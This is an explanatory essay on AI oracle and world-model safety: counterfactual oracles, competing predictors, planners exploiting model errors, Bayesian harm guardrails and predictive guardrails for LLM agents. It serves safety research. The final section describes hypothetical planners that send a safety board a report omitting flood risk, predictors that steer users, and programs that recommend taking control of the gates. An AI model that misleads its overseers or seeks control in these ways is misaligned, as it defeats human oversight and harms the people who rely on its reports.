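The counterfactual oracle breaks the link between an answer's effects and its score. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, describe how it works. The oracle answers a question, and a random draw decides whether anyone will see the answer. Usually the system shuts the oracle down with zero reward, and people then read the answer. Occasionally there is an "erasure": nobody reads the answer, and an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the oracle on it. The reward is

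R = I_E · S(outcome, answer),

where I_E is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, and S is a proper scoring rule. Only unread answers earn anything, and an unread answer can't influence the outcome, so the oracle does best by reporting what it expects to happen if nobody reads its answer. That leaves it no self-fulfilling answers to choose between, as long as it can't tamper with the automatic scorer.

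Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody read the forecast, profits ranged from 0 to 25. If investors read it, a company's profit became 70 percent of what it would have been plus 60 percent of the forecast. A company on course to earn 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The self-consistent forecast was 10.5, because the company would then have earned 10.5. The network's error fell to zero on unread forecasts but not on those investors read, where the profit formula implies a typical miss of about 4.4.

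The design makes the oracle less useful even when its answers are accurate. During an erasure, people get no answer. They also can't ask a second oracle the same question, because the first might then predict the effects of the second one's answer. The automatic scorer must be able to evaluate the result, so "Will this treatment work?" gets an informative answer only if somebody tests the treatment during erasures. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a version in which erasures happen only inside the oracle's planning model, so people never lose a real answer.

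Heitzig objects that "assuming I never read this answer" describes the wrong world, since anyone who asks the question intends to read the answer. In the startup example, the chance of success is 0.4 if the oracle gives no answer, but falls to 0.31 once the founder and her investors read "0.4".

The objection is right if the founder wants to know what will happen, but it is weaker if she wants a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* notes that people who ask about future risks want predictions that defeat themselves. If the reservoir operator would hold the water without a forecast, the counterfactual answer is 0.1, which is what the founder needs to know.

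But suppose she is cautious and would release the water if she heard nothing. The counterfactual answer is then 0. If she holds the water because she takes this to mean that the storm is harmless, the village faces a risk of 0.1. The method is therefore most dangerous where people already take precautions, because the forecast is based on those precautions and its readers may drop them.

### Asking about each action

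The operator can avoid this trap by asking separately what will happen if she holds and if she releases. Climate scientists similarly forecast temperatures for several emissions scenarios. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proves that such a forecast has exactly one correct answer if all of its influence on the outcome passes through the action named in the question. If the forecast also leads villagers to pile up sandbags, the guarantee no longer holds, and the question has to specify the sandbagging too.

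Scoring these forecasts restores the predictor's incentive to steer, because only the chosen action produces an outcome to score. Hudson retells an example by Othman and Sandholm in which action A succeeds with probability 0.5 and action B with probability 0.25. If the predictor reports both probabilities honestly, the user picks A, and the predictor's expected log loss is 0.693. If it falsely gives A a probability of 0.2 but reports B honestly, the user picks B. This lowers the predictor's expected loss to 0.562 and halves the user's chance of success.

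Hudson's remedy is to make two or more predictors compete. Each one forecasts the result of every action, and its reward is its own score minus the average score of its rivals. Steering the user to B no longer raises a predictor's reward, because it improves every predictor's score equally. Misreporting A's chance lowers its reward. Suppose one predictor gives A a chance of 0.2 while its rival gives the true chance, 0.5. The user believes the more favourable forecast for each action, so she picks A. The first predictor's expected loss is 0.916 and its rival's is 0.693, so the first predictor's expected score is 0.223 worse.

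Hudson proves that whenever the predictors are in equilibrium, so that none could do better by changing only its own forecasts, the user takes the best action and gets accurate forecasts for it. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum competition can achieve this. Such rules are useful because nobody has to specify how good each outcome is.

The experiment used a simulated world with eight actions and eight outcomes. To encourage manipulation, Hudson trained the models with gradients that included the effect of their forecasts on the user's choice. Models trained without competition became very accurate about the chosen actions, because they had influenced the choice. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the user's utility stopped improving. For models trained in zero-sum competition, accuracy and utility both kept rising.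 In another test, competition between two different forecasts from the same model removed manipulation the model had already learned. It did so faster and more completely than training in which forecasts could no longer affect the user's choice.

This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from a very small world. The proofs assume that every predictor knows the true probabilities, and two predictors with the same mistaken belief wouldn't correct each other. Forecasts for actions nobody takes can also stay inaccurate, unless the user sometimes chooses at random among the acceptable actions.

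The user also has to describe the actions in enough detail. In Hudson's example, a professor asks about restaurants without saying which dish they would order, so a predictor could still influence that choice. More detail means many more actions to compare, but repeatedly halving the list finds the best of a thousand in about ten comparisons.

Boeken and colleagues show that ordinary proper scoring rules fail here in general. One of their solutions is to score an estimate of the gap between the forecast and the true probability. Suppose an event can happen twice, independently, after the same forecast p, with results y₁ and y₂, each 1 or 0. The product (p − y₁)(p − y₂) then averages (p − q)², where q is the true probability. A forecast that matches the true probability averages zero however unpredictable the event is, so the score doesn't reward steering towards a predictable world. This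 method needs repeated outcomes, which a single startup can't supply, and it gives the founder's three answers the same score.

### Letting audited code choose

Scientist AI removes the predictor's choice between tied, self-fulfilling answers. Bengio and colleagues have the scaffold query the predictor for the probability of the outcome if a given answer p were released. The release counts as an intervention, so announcing 0.9 is not evidence that the startup was already strong. Each candidate p then has only one correct probability.

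The scaffold then looks for candidates that match the resulting probability, and picks one using written criteria that people can audit. One suggested criterion is to prefer the answer with the lowest predicted probability of harm. If the designers count the startup's failure as a harm, the scaffold reports 0.9 to the founder. The AI has no discretion, but whoever wrote the rule has decided to encourage her investors. People can inspect that decision and argue about it, which they couldn't easily do if it were made inside a neural network.

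If no self-consistent answer exists, Bengio and colleagues allow the scaffold to release the one that comes closest. This would be dangerous for the operator with a village in the valley. She holds the water at any forecast up to 0.05, and the true risk is then 0.1, so the smallest gap in that range is 0.05. Any higher forecast makes her release the water, which reduces the risk to 0 and makes the gap larger than 0.05. The closest answer is therefore 0.05, which is half the true risk and leads her to hold the water above the village. A rule that put the risk of harm first would avoid this, so the order of the criteria matters as well as the criteria themselves. The scaffold could also decline to answer, or answer the question about each action instead.

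### Reporting a set of answers

Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities, chosen by a rule that determines the set uniquely. Requiring only that the set contain the true probability is not enough. The founder's {0.1} and {0.9} both meet this requirement, so the oracle would still have to choose between them, and the full range from 0 to 1 meets it for any question.

Heitzig therefore asks what would happen if readers acted on any part of the answer. Let f(C) be the probability of the event if the oracle reports the set C, and f(∅) the probability if it declines to answer. The operator

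F(C) = { f(C′) : C′ is any part of C, including none of it }

collects all the probabilities that could result. A set is strongly self-consistent if F(C) = C: no way of using the answer can make it wrong, and it includes nothing that couldn't happen. Making C larger never removes anything from F(C). The Knaster–Tarski theorem then guarantees that at least one such set exists, and that one of them, the least fixed point, lies inside all the others. The oracle reports that one.

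For the reservoir, a program can find the answer in three steps. Suppose the operator holds the water if she hears nothing.

1. Start with no answer. She holds, so the flood risk is 0.1. The set is now {0.1}.
2. If she acts on 0.1, she releases, and the risk is 0. The set is now {0, 0.1}.
3. If she acts on 0, she holds, and the risk is 0.1. If she hears both numbers and prepares for the worse one, she releases, and the risk is 0. Neither result is new, so the search ends.

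The oracle reports "0 or 0.1". No single number would have been correct, but this report is less useful to her than the forecast for each action, which matches the same two numbers to holding and releasing.

In the startup example, Heitzig assumes that an ambiguous answer unsettles the founder and pulls her chances back towards 0.4. The least fixed point then contains everything from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus scattered values up to 0.40. It leaves out 0.8 and 0.9 because the search starts at 0.4, below the tipping point at 0.8. An alternative rule includes all the self-consistent answers from the start and gives the range 0.10 to 0.90. This rule treats the self-consistent answers equally, but such a wide range gives the founder very little information.

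The result is simpler if the oracle must report an interval and readers never react to a range more extremely than to some single number in it. If a higher announcement also never lowers the true probability, the interval runs from the probability when the oracle gives no answer to the value that repeated asking would reach. On the startup curve, repeated asking gives 0.40, then 0.31, then 0.23, and eventually 0.10, so the oracle reports 0.10 to 0.40.

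Heitzig suggests using such a rule in Scientist AI's scaffold, where it could replace the choice between self-consistent answers. A guardrail could also judge an action by the upper end of a range of harm estimates. People would still have to choose between the narrow and the even-handed version, and accept that some answers will be too wide to guide a decision.

The system no longer chooses the answer, but its estimates of how people would react still determine it. If it estimated the founder's chance without an announcement at 0.81 instead of 0.79, the reported interval would jump from 0.10–0.79 to 0.81–0.90. These estimates are hard to correct from outcomes, because each question produces a result for only one announcement, and Heitzig leaves open how to estimate the results of the others. A slight bias in the estimates could still steer the founder, so the rule's neutrality depends on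 how the predictor was trained.

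## How wrong world models lead planners astray

A world model with no goals can still contribute to a disaster if its predictions are wrong, because a planner acts on them. If the reservoir operator's model understates the flood risk, her planning program may hold the water and endanger the village, although neither the program nor the model aims at a flood. The damage also depends on the planner. Small errors can build up over a long plan, and a thorough search tends to find plans that look good because of large errors.

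### Errors that build up

To look several steps ahead, a planner feeds each predicted state back into the model as the starting point for the next prediction. If the model gets each step right 98 percent of the time and its errors are independent, a 50-step prediction has about a 36 percent chance (0.98⁵⁰) of containing no errors. At 100 steps, the chance is about 13 percent.

This result depends heavily on errors at different steps being independent. Suppose the model is perfect at 49 dams out of 50 and always wrong at the other one. Its accuracy per step is still 98 percent, but 98 percent of its 50-step predictions now contain no errors. Dependence can also make predictions worse, because one wrong state may lead the model into conditions that its training data never covered, where it makes more errors. Replanning often and predicting fewer steps ahead both limit this build-up. But as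 Wang and colleagues point out, a planner that looks only a few steps ahead ignores any later harm.

Many errors make no difference to a plan. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to predict what text-based environments would return after each action. In TextWorld, a set of text adventures, one model's predictions matched the real text exactly 71 percent of the time. When agents chose their actions inside the model and the researchers replayed those actions in the real game, the actions succeeded 92 percent as often as those of agents that played the real game directly. If every mismatch ruined the plan and mismatches were independent, only 3 percent of ten-step plans would survive. A mismatch can be harmless partly because differently worded descriptions can refer to the same state.

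In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the same kind of model was more accurate, at 79 percent, but the replayed actions succeeded only 67 percent as often. The model had trouble generating realistic search results. Starting its predictions from real search results raised the relative success rate for the GPT-4o agent from 56 percent to nearly 100 percent.

### Errors that a search finds

Suppose the operator's program compares 100 equally good gate schedules, and the model's score for each one is off by random noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 point. The scores are right on average, but the program picks the schedule with the highest score, which is about 2.5 points too high. Comparing more schedules makes this error larger.

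| Schedules compared | How much the winner's score overstates its value |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 |

Model exploitation is a planner's tendency to choose plans that look good only because the world model is wrong about them. It resembles the optimism that comes from conditioning on success, but the planner selects favourable mistakes in the model instead of lucky events in the world, so it can happen even when the world is deterministic.

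The winner may still be a good choice. If the schedules' true values vary as much as the noise does, the best-looking of 100 appears about 3.5 points better than average and is really about 1.8 points better. Rare, large errors are more dangerous. Suppose the model overrates one schedule in a thousand by 10 points, perhaps because that schedule opens and shuts the gates faster than any operator has. A search over 100 schedules has about a 10 percent chance of including an overrated one. A search over 10,000 almost certainly includes at least one, and an overrated schedule will then get the highest score.

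Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured this effect in published world models for simulated robots. Their main planner tries 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, generates new sequences similar to those, and repeats this 30 times. In a task called Wall, the robot must get through a door between two rooms. The researchers ran the planner on 148 problems and carried out its current plan after every round of the search.

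The success rate rose to 56 percent after 11 rounds, then fell to 39 percent after 30 and 28 percent after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. By round 30, the planner had replaced a working plan with a failing one on 52 percent of the problems it had solved earlier. The researchers tested thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14 to 68 percent of the problems solved earlier. In the other six, it failed on 8 percent or less.

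The model's output gave almost no indication of which plans would fail. Given a failing plan and a working plan for the Wall task, a test based on predicted cost would identify the failing one 51 percent of the time. Checking whether the predicted states looked unlike the training data worked little better. Limiting the robot to actions within the range of that data helped on Wall but not on a task with a cube, where the failing plans combined ordinary actions into sequences whose outcomes the model mispredicted.

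Tian and colleagues' remedy is to check each plan against the states predicted for it. A small network estimates the total movement needed to get from one predicted state to the next, and the planner penalises the plan if its actions add up to a different movement. This raised success on Wall from 39 to 76 percent and added at most about 3 percent to planning time. When the planner kept replanning from new observations, the check still raised success on the cube task from 70 to 81 percent, so replanning alone had not removed the problem.

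Some planning failures come from the search rather than the model. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) counts a failure as a search error if another planner could have avoided it with the same model, cost function and computing budget. Having the planner hold each decision for several steps, instead of choosing every small action independently, raised success in ten of thirteen settings and did not significantly lower it in any. A low success rate alone therefore doesn't show that the world model is bad.

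### Why average accuracy misses the problem

Overrating one schedule by 10 points adds only 0.01 points to the model's average error over a thousand schedules. A test on typical schedules would hardly show the error, but the planner picks the schedule with the highest predicted score, which may be the overrated one.

Even with two actions, the size of an error is a poor guide to its effect. A true flood risk of 0.1 looked like 0.027 in the earlier operators' log, and that error was enough to make the operator wrongly hold the water. A model that gave 0.2 would be further from the truth, but holding would then score −20 and she would rightly release the water. Wang and colleagues call an error decision-critical if it changes something that matters for safety, such as which plan ranks highest or whether a plan counts as acceptable.

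*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) builds its definition of exploitation on such reversals. Let J(π) be the average score of policy π. A model is exploitable if there are two policies for which

J_true(π) > J_true(π′) but J_model(π′) > J_model(π).

The paper proves that if the planner can choose from all policies, including ones that change over time, every imperfect model is exploitable unless it ranks all the policies correctly or gives them all the same score. Restricting the planner to a finite list of policies doesn't guarantee safety either.

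The theorem shows that reversals exist, but not that they are large or that a planner will find them. A reversal between two policies that differ by a thousandth of a point satisfies the definition. The paper therefore also introduces a weaker notion of exploitation and derives a planning horizon within which a planner can avoid it.

*Same World, Different Knowledge* (2026) reports a robot control experiment in which several predictors had widely different position errors but no detectable difference in success rates. However, one of the models lost most of its success when its values for the robot's mass and thrust were wrong. Ranking the models by average prediction error would have been little help to developers deciding which errors to fix.

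### Pessimism and ensembles

A common defence is to train several world models on the same data from different random starting points and average their scores. If four models' errors are independent, averaging reduces the overestimate for the top-scoring of 100 equally good schedules from 2.5 points to about 1.3. But models trained on the same data share many of their mistakes. If half the variance of their errors is common to all of them, the overestimate is 2.0 points with four models, and adding more models cannot bring it below 1.8.

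Pessimistic planning also uses disagreement between the models as a warning. It scores a plan by

average score − λ × spread of the scores,

where λ sets how cautious the planner is. Suppose five models score one gate schedule at 98, 94, 80, 66 and 62, and another at 78, 77, 76, 75 and 74. The first has the higher average, 80 against 76, but its standard deviation is 14.4 against 1.4. With λ = 1, the first schedule scores 65.6 and the second 74.6, so the planner picks the second.

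This protects the operator only if the models disagree where they are wrong. If the log contains no severe storms with the gates shut, all five models may confidently predict a dry valley. Wang and colleagues cite COMBO, a paper that presents a method for learning from fixed records and reports settings where explicit uncertainty estimates were unreliable enough to harm performance.

A planner can also stay close to familiar actions. *Back on Track* (2026) describes a robot planner that searches around the action an existing policy would take, which reduces exploitation of the world model but does not eliminate it. As *SAFER* (2026) notes, such caution also rules out any improvement that lies outside the training data. Exploring beyond that data would improve the model, but in driving it means having accidents. SAFER instead stages failures offline, has an expert annotate them, and refits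 the model on the states that the planner reaches.

Retraining on failures can work well. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) found that a planner trained inside a fixed model had learned to rely on impossible grasps. When the robot's hand missed a cube, the model still predicted that the cube would stick to it. Better search could not fix this. The researchers ran the planner, added its failures to the model's training data and retrained both the model and the planner. On harder problems, success rose from 83 to 89 percent with one world model and from 67 to 85 percent with another. The researchers could not say when the exploitation would return, since the new planner can search for whatever errors remain.

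### A bound on the probability of harm

Planning for the worst model in a set forbids too much if the set includes far-fetched models. Averaging over models, as the Scientist AI guardrail does, can overlook a minority view that happens to be right. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, look for a theory between these extremes that is both cautious and plausible. Given data D and a proposed action a, they choose

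τ̃ = the theory τ that maximises P(τ | D) · P(harm | a, τ).

The guardrail then blocks the action if the probability of harm under τ̃ is above a limit.

The operator's two hydrological models, for example, estimate the flood risk from holding at 0.02 and 0.18. If the pessimistic model has a posterior of 0.2, the products of posterior and risk are 0.2 × 0.18 = 0.036 for that model and 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016 for the other. The rule picks the pessimistic model, so the guardrail uses a risk of 0.18. If the pessimistic model's posterior falls to 0.05, the products are 0.009 and 0.019, so the guardrail uses 0.02. The rule switches models when the pessimistic model's posterior drops below 0.1.

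The guarantee for this rule assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed source, and that the true theory is on the list with a prior above zero. If both hold, the true theory outweighs all the others after some number of observations, which nobody knows in advance. From then on, the true probability of harm is never higher than the probability under τ̃.

A planner's data are rarely independent, because its earlier actions affect what it observes. The posterior probability of the true theory may then never approach 1, but it is unlikely to fall far below its prior. Bengio and colleagues show that one divided by this posterior never rises on average. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior.

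The second rule therefore keeps a whole set of theories. It ranks them by posterior, and keeps each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and every theory ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

P(harm | a, true theory) ≤ the highest P(harm | a, τ) among the theories kept,

for every action and at every time.

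Suppose the operator starts with a prior of one half on each model and wants 95 percent confidence, so α is just under 0.025. If she holds the water in every storm and the valley stays dry, the first rule switches to the optimistic model after 13 storms, while the second drops the pessimistic model only after 21. If the pessimistic model is true, the valley has about a 7.6 percent chance of staying dry through 13 storms in a row and about a 1.5 percent chance of staying dry through 21, so the second rule is less likely to reject the pessimistic model when it is true.

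The drawback is that a guardrail with a 5 percent limit forbids holding at the start under either rule. She then never sees the dry storms that would be evidence against the pessimistic model, unless she can learn from someone else's dam. Bengio and colleagues list over-caution as an open problem and suggest giving the agent a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour.

Their experiment shows the same trade-off. An agent repeatedly chooses among ten slot-machine arms, each described by ten yes-or-no features. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features pay, so there are 1,024 possible theories of which features pay. The machine explodes if a single reward exceeds a threshold, so pursuing higher rewards can conflict with safety. For each guardrail, the researchers ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 choices.

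With a small α, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near 1, it rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. With intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged over the theories. A guarantee at the 95 percent level would need α below 0.05 / 1,024, or about 0.00005, which is at the very cautious end of the range. With a large α, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50 percent chance of causing an explosion.

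The second rule has an unexpected advantage when an agent could tamper with the record of harm. The theories "the valley floods" and "the gauge reports a flood" predict the same data while the gauge works, so evidence from that period cannot distinguish them. If α is small enough, the rule keeps both theories. The guardrail can then block the first attempt to tamper with the gauge, provided that tampering counts as a harm under the first theory.

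The theorem assumes exact posteriors, but a real system would have to estimate them with a neural network. Bengio and colleagues ask how to stop the agent that proposes actions from learning to find loopholes in the risk estimates. Finding such loopholes would be another case of model exploitation, with the guardrail as the target.

### From a wrong prediction to an unsafe act

Wang and colleagues' October 2026 survey of 163 works traces failures through six stages. The reservoir examples here are illustrations.

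| Stage | How it could fail at the reservoir |
|---|---|
| Data and observations | The log contains no severe storms with the gates shut |
| State and memory | The program still lists a gate as open after a worker has shut it |
| Dynamics and imagination | The model underestimates how fast rain runs off the hills |
| Evaluation and planning | The score leaves out the campers below the dam |
| Action and control | The gates take an hour to open, and the order comes too late |
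| Feedback and update | The log pairs a proposed action with the result of a different one |

Wang and colleagues assign each failure to the earliest stage at which something relevant to safety went wrong. If the log lacks severe storms, the model may underestimate their danger, the planner may then choose to hold back water, and the valley may flood. They would attribute this failure to the data. To trace the flood to that cause, investigators would need a record of what the program observed, what it predicted for each option and what the gates actually did.

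A safety system can cause a failure at the last stage. Suppose the program proposes holding the water, but an automatic override opens the gates and the valley stays dry. If the log records "hold" followed by a dry night, the next model will underestimate the risk of holding. This error grows as the override prevents more floods.

Few studies in the survey trace an error from prediction to harm. Few tests measure both a model's confidence about hazardous actions and the risk of the plans chosen from its predictions. Investigators can use the six stages to decide where to look for a fault, but not to estimate how often each kind occurs.

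### Accuracy, calibration and use

A test of a world model can measure its accuracy, its calibration on rare harms, or whether its predictions change decisions. A model can do well on one of these and poorly on the others.

Accuracy is the share of predictions that match what happens. If 20 of an agent's 1,000 actions are harmful, a predictor that classifies every action as safe is 98 percent accurate, but its recall, the share of harmful actions it flags, is zero.

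A model is calibrated on rare harms if disasters to which it assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 happen about once in 1,000 cases. If the true rate is 1 in 100, the model is wrong by a factor of ten, but this adds less than 0.0001 to its average squared error, which is too little to notice in an overall score. A small test may not include any disasters at all.

A model that can depict a disaster may still be wrong about how likely it is. The 2026 survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* notes that prompting a video model for rare failures determines which ones appear but doesn't show how frequent they are. It recommends proper scoring rules, calibration curves and sample sizes suited to the rarity of the event. Wang and colleagues add that calibration over all plans isn't enough, because the planner carries out only the plans with the most attractive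 predictions.

Even a perfectly accurate and calibrated model does no good if the agent ignores it. The most direct way to test whether predictions affect decisions is to alter the predictions and see whether the agent's actions change.

### When agents benefit from a world model

In WebShop, an agent can't undo a purchase. Li and colleagues had agents use a world model before checking out to predict whether the purchase would satisfy the customer's request. If the model predicted that it wouldn't, the agent kept shopping. All seven agents tested did better with these checks than without them.

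| Agent | No checks | Up to 2 | Up to 4 | Up to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 17.7% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 25.6% |
| GPT-5 | 51.0% | 53.3% | 53.8% | 51.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0% | 62.0% | 65.0% | 62.0% |

More checks did not always improve results. Li and colleagues explain that repeated checking changes the agent's behaviour and moves it away from situations covered by the model's training. Selection may also contribute, because an agent that keeps trying until it passes a check has more chances to pass through a model error.

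The model's reliability also depended on which agents' behaviour it had learned from. In SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory, a model trained only on GPT-4o's actions worked poorly for the weaker GPT-4o-mini. Actions that GPT-4o-mini chose inside the model succeeded in SciWorld itself only 49 percent as often as actions it chose there directly. Training the model on a mixture of four agents' actions raised this to 81 percent. A planner that explores unusual actions would have the same problem, because the training data contain few examples of such actions.

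In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) removed prediction error by giving nine models that read text and images an exact copy of the environment to try actions in. The tasks included crossing a frozen lake and pushing boxes to their goals. Average success fell for six models, stayed the same for one, and rose by only one or two percentage points for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini.

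Some models hardly used the simulator, such as Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which tried it on 7 percent of tasks. Llama-4-Maverick used it on nearly all tasks and scored 8 points lower than it did without the simulator. Forcing the models to simulate before acting lowered average performance on every task. The agents often got stuck in loops, replanned without making progress or misread the simulated result. Qian and colleagues recommend comparing alternatives, but the agents tended to test a single guess.

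Success was lower when agents called the simulator more often, although this may be partly because they made more calls on harder tasks. The comparison of the same models with and without the simulator is stronger evidence, and it shows that these agents could not make good use of even a perfect world model without further training. Newer models may do better.

### Guardrails that predict harm

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) compared three arrangements to test whether predictions make agents safer. In the first, the agent had no outside predictor. In the second, it could consult one but was free to ignore the advice. In the third, a guardrail checked every eligible action and sent it back for revision if the predicted risk was too high.

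Four models acted as agents on office tasks with rules about access and privacy, and on simulated household tasks. By default, the same underlying model both acted and predicted. The office figures are scores out of 100 for following the rules, and the household figures are the percentage of tasks completed and confirmed safe.

| Agent | Office: none | Office: optional | Office: compulsory | Household: none | Household: optional | Household: compulsory |
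|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 23.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 20.4 | 20.0 | 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 28.3 | 28.9 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 27.5 | 22.0 | 26.0 |

In the office tasks, the compulsory check made all four agents safer, a better result than the paper's title suggests. But GLM's task completion score fell from 85.7 to 77.3, and Terra's from 89.8 to 85.2. Across the agents, acting with the check used about six times as many tokens as acting without it. In the household tasks, the check raised confirmed safe success only for Gemini.

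Agents consulted the optional predictor in 25 to 47 percent of office tasks and usually changed their next action afterwards, but they corrected unsafe actions at most 20 percent of the time.

These results suggest that the first kind of failure comes from how the system connects predictions to actions. Zhao and colleagues then tested the predictions themselves by giving seven models recorded runs and asking whether the current action, or a particular later one, would break a safety rule. Several models had high overall accuracy but missed many of the risky actions, and their recall often dropped sharply for later actions, which is a serious weakness in a guardrail meant to catch delayed harm. *False Prophets* (July 2026), a security study, concludes more generally that when a world model's predictions determine which actions may run, a wrong prediction can let a harmful one through.

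Zhao and colleagues tested whether agents used the content of the guardrail's predictions by replacing its explanations with irrelevant text. With Qwen as the agent, this raised the office safety score from 85.1 to 88.6 but lowered task completion from 82.4 to 71.9. The altered version kept the original verdict on whether the action was risky, so the result does not show that the predictions were useless. It suggests that Qwen was safer because actions were blocked, not because of the explanations. For Gemini, the same change lowered both scores.

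Reversing the verdicts as well gave Qwen its highest safety score, 90.1, but lowered its task completion to 13.7. Gemini's safety score reached 100 and its completion fell to 4.7. An agent that gets almost nothing done breaks few rules, so a safety score is not very informative without a completion score.

In another version, the guardrail ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and reported the result instead of predicting it. This raised Gemini's safety score from 72.2 to 82.4, so poor predictions had been lowering its score. The change made almost no difference for Qwen or GLM. Checking each action correctly does not make a whole sequence safe if the agent ignores the results of earlier checks when choosing later actions.

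One of the household runs combined several of these failures. The agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The guardrail rightly blocked this and advised switching off the strip first. The agent tried, but the simulated strip had no working switch, so it proposed pouring again. The predictor's output still described the strip as live but put the risk at 0.45, below the limit of 0.7. The guardrail therefore let the agent pour, and the run failed both its safety check and its task.

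## Whether goals return when the model is used to plan

A perfect world model would prevent the failures that come from wrong predictions, but a planner could still use it to choose a harmful plan whose results the model predicted correctly. The main objection to relying on predictors without goals rests on this possibility. It has two premises and a conclusion:

- A predictor combined with a search for high-scoring plans is a goal-directed system.
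- A strong enough search finds plans that deceive people or gain power, if those plans score well.
- Removing goals from the predictor therefore only moves the danger to the planner.

Bengio and colleagues accept that people could use Scientist AI this way, since their guarantees cover only goals that arise inside the predictor.

### A predictor with a search attached

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed in 2011 that advanced AI could be a tool instead of an agent. Under his definitions, which Gwern Branwen quotes in the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, both calculate which action would maximise some parameter. A tool then shows that action to people, while an agent carries it out. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver can ignore.

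By these definitions, the reservoir program is a tool when it recommends releasing water and an agent when it opens the gates. The agent version clearly pursues a goal, because changing how it scores floods can change what it does without changing any of its predictions. The goal belongs to the combined system, as it did when someone attached a move-picker to a chess evaluator.

A program that only displays its answers can still be dangerous if it chooses the wording for its effect. *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"*, a forum discussion of Karnofsky's idea, considers a program that searches for a report that will rid a patient of a disease, and finds one so frightening that the patient kills himself, which ends the disease at no cost. One participant replied that a real tool would work out the answer first and then present it without optimising the presentation.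 This is a sound design rule, but developers have to follow it deliberately.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Gwern also quotes, worries that a sophisticated search might plan how to search, and that this plan could begin with acquiring more computers and removing anyone likely to interrupt. This requires a search that can carry out plans about its own operation. The robot planner that Tian and colleagues tested cannot do this, because it tries a fixed number of action sequences for a fixed number of rounds.

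### Plans that work by misleading people

Suppose the reservoir program also writes the report on its plan, and a safety board decides whether to approve the plan. The plan is worth 90 points if approved, and the fallback is worth 70. With an accurate report, the probability of approval is 0.6, so the expected score is 82. With a report that leaves out the flood risk, the probability is 0.95 and the expected score is 89. The planner sends the misleading report because its expected score is higher. Its objective doesn't include honesty, and the world model has correctly predicted how the board will react.

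*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (Steven Byrnes, 2026), on artificial superintelligence, argues that planning algorithms behave like this by default, because developers design them to maximise an objective by any means available. Even a penalty for lying applies only to the lies that somebody detects, so it is in effect a penalty for getting caught. Byrnes's evidence is the experience of people who built planning and reinforcement learning systems before language models became dominant. Much of that experience comes from games and simulations, so it supports the claim that planners exploit loopholes better than the claim that they deceive people.

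Plans that give the AI more power can score well too. *Tools want to become agents*, a short forum essay, points out that the best plan for reaching a goal uses all the resources available, and the AI is one of them. A program that searches for the best way to run a reservoir might therefore recommend that the operator give it control of the gates. The program reacts faster than she does, so the recommendation could even be correct, which would make it hard to refuse.

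The second premise requires that these plans score well. A program that can only hold or release water can't issue a misleading report. The premise applies to planners that can send messages, spend money or write code, and whose scores depend on how people respond. The search also has to find the plan. Today's planners often settle instead on plans that score well only because of errors in the model, as the robot experiments showed.

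### What moving the goal achieves

Removing goals from the predictor does more than move the danger to the planner, because people can find, limit or delete a goal in a planner's code much more easily than one learned in training and stored in a network's weights. But the protections this makes possible all have limits.

A written objective can be narrow, such as the water level in one valley over one night. When nobody can write down what they want, developers often train a second network to predict how people would rate each outcome, which hides the objective in a network again. The business around the planner can also have an objective that is not in the planner itself. Gwern suggests that Google Maps may be a "secret agent", because Google probably tests versions on its users and keeps those that increase traffic and advertising revenue. At YouTube, engineers replaced a system that predicted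 the next video with one trained by reinforcement learning. Its lead researcher said in 2019 that this was the site's largest launch improvement in two years, partly because it could lead users "toward a different state".

Short horizons remove the reward for slow schemes, since a planner that scores only the next six hours gains nothing from influence it could use next year. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, a study of how to use powerful predictors safely, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) think that planning with predictions of a few days to a week might be safe, though still quite risky. One use they suggest is finding the arguments most likely to persuade other developers to slow down. As this example shows, a planner with a short horizon can still manipulate people, because manipulation can work within days.

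People can also make the final choice themselves, but this slows the system down. If a human check takes half the time of each trade, speeding up everything else can at most double the rate of trading. People may also stop adding anything useful. Gwern describes chess contests in which people and computers played as teams, and the people at first improved on the computer's suggestions. By about 2007, human mistakes, including misclicks, decided more and more games.

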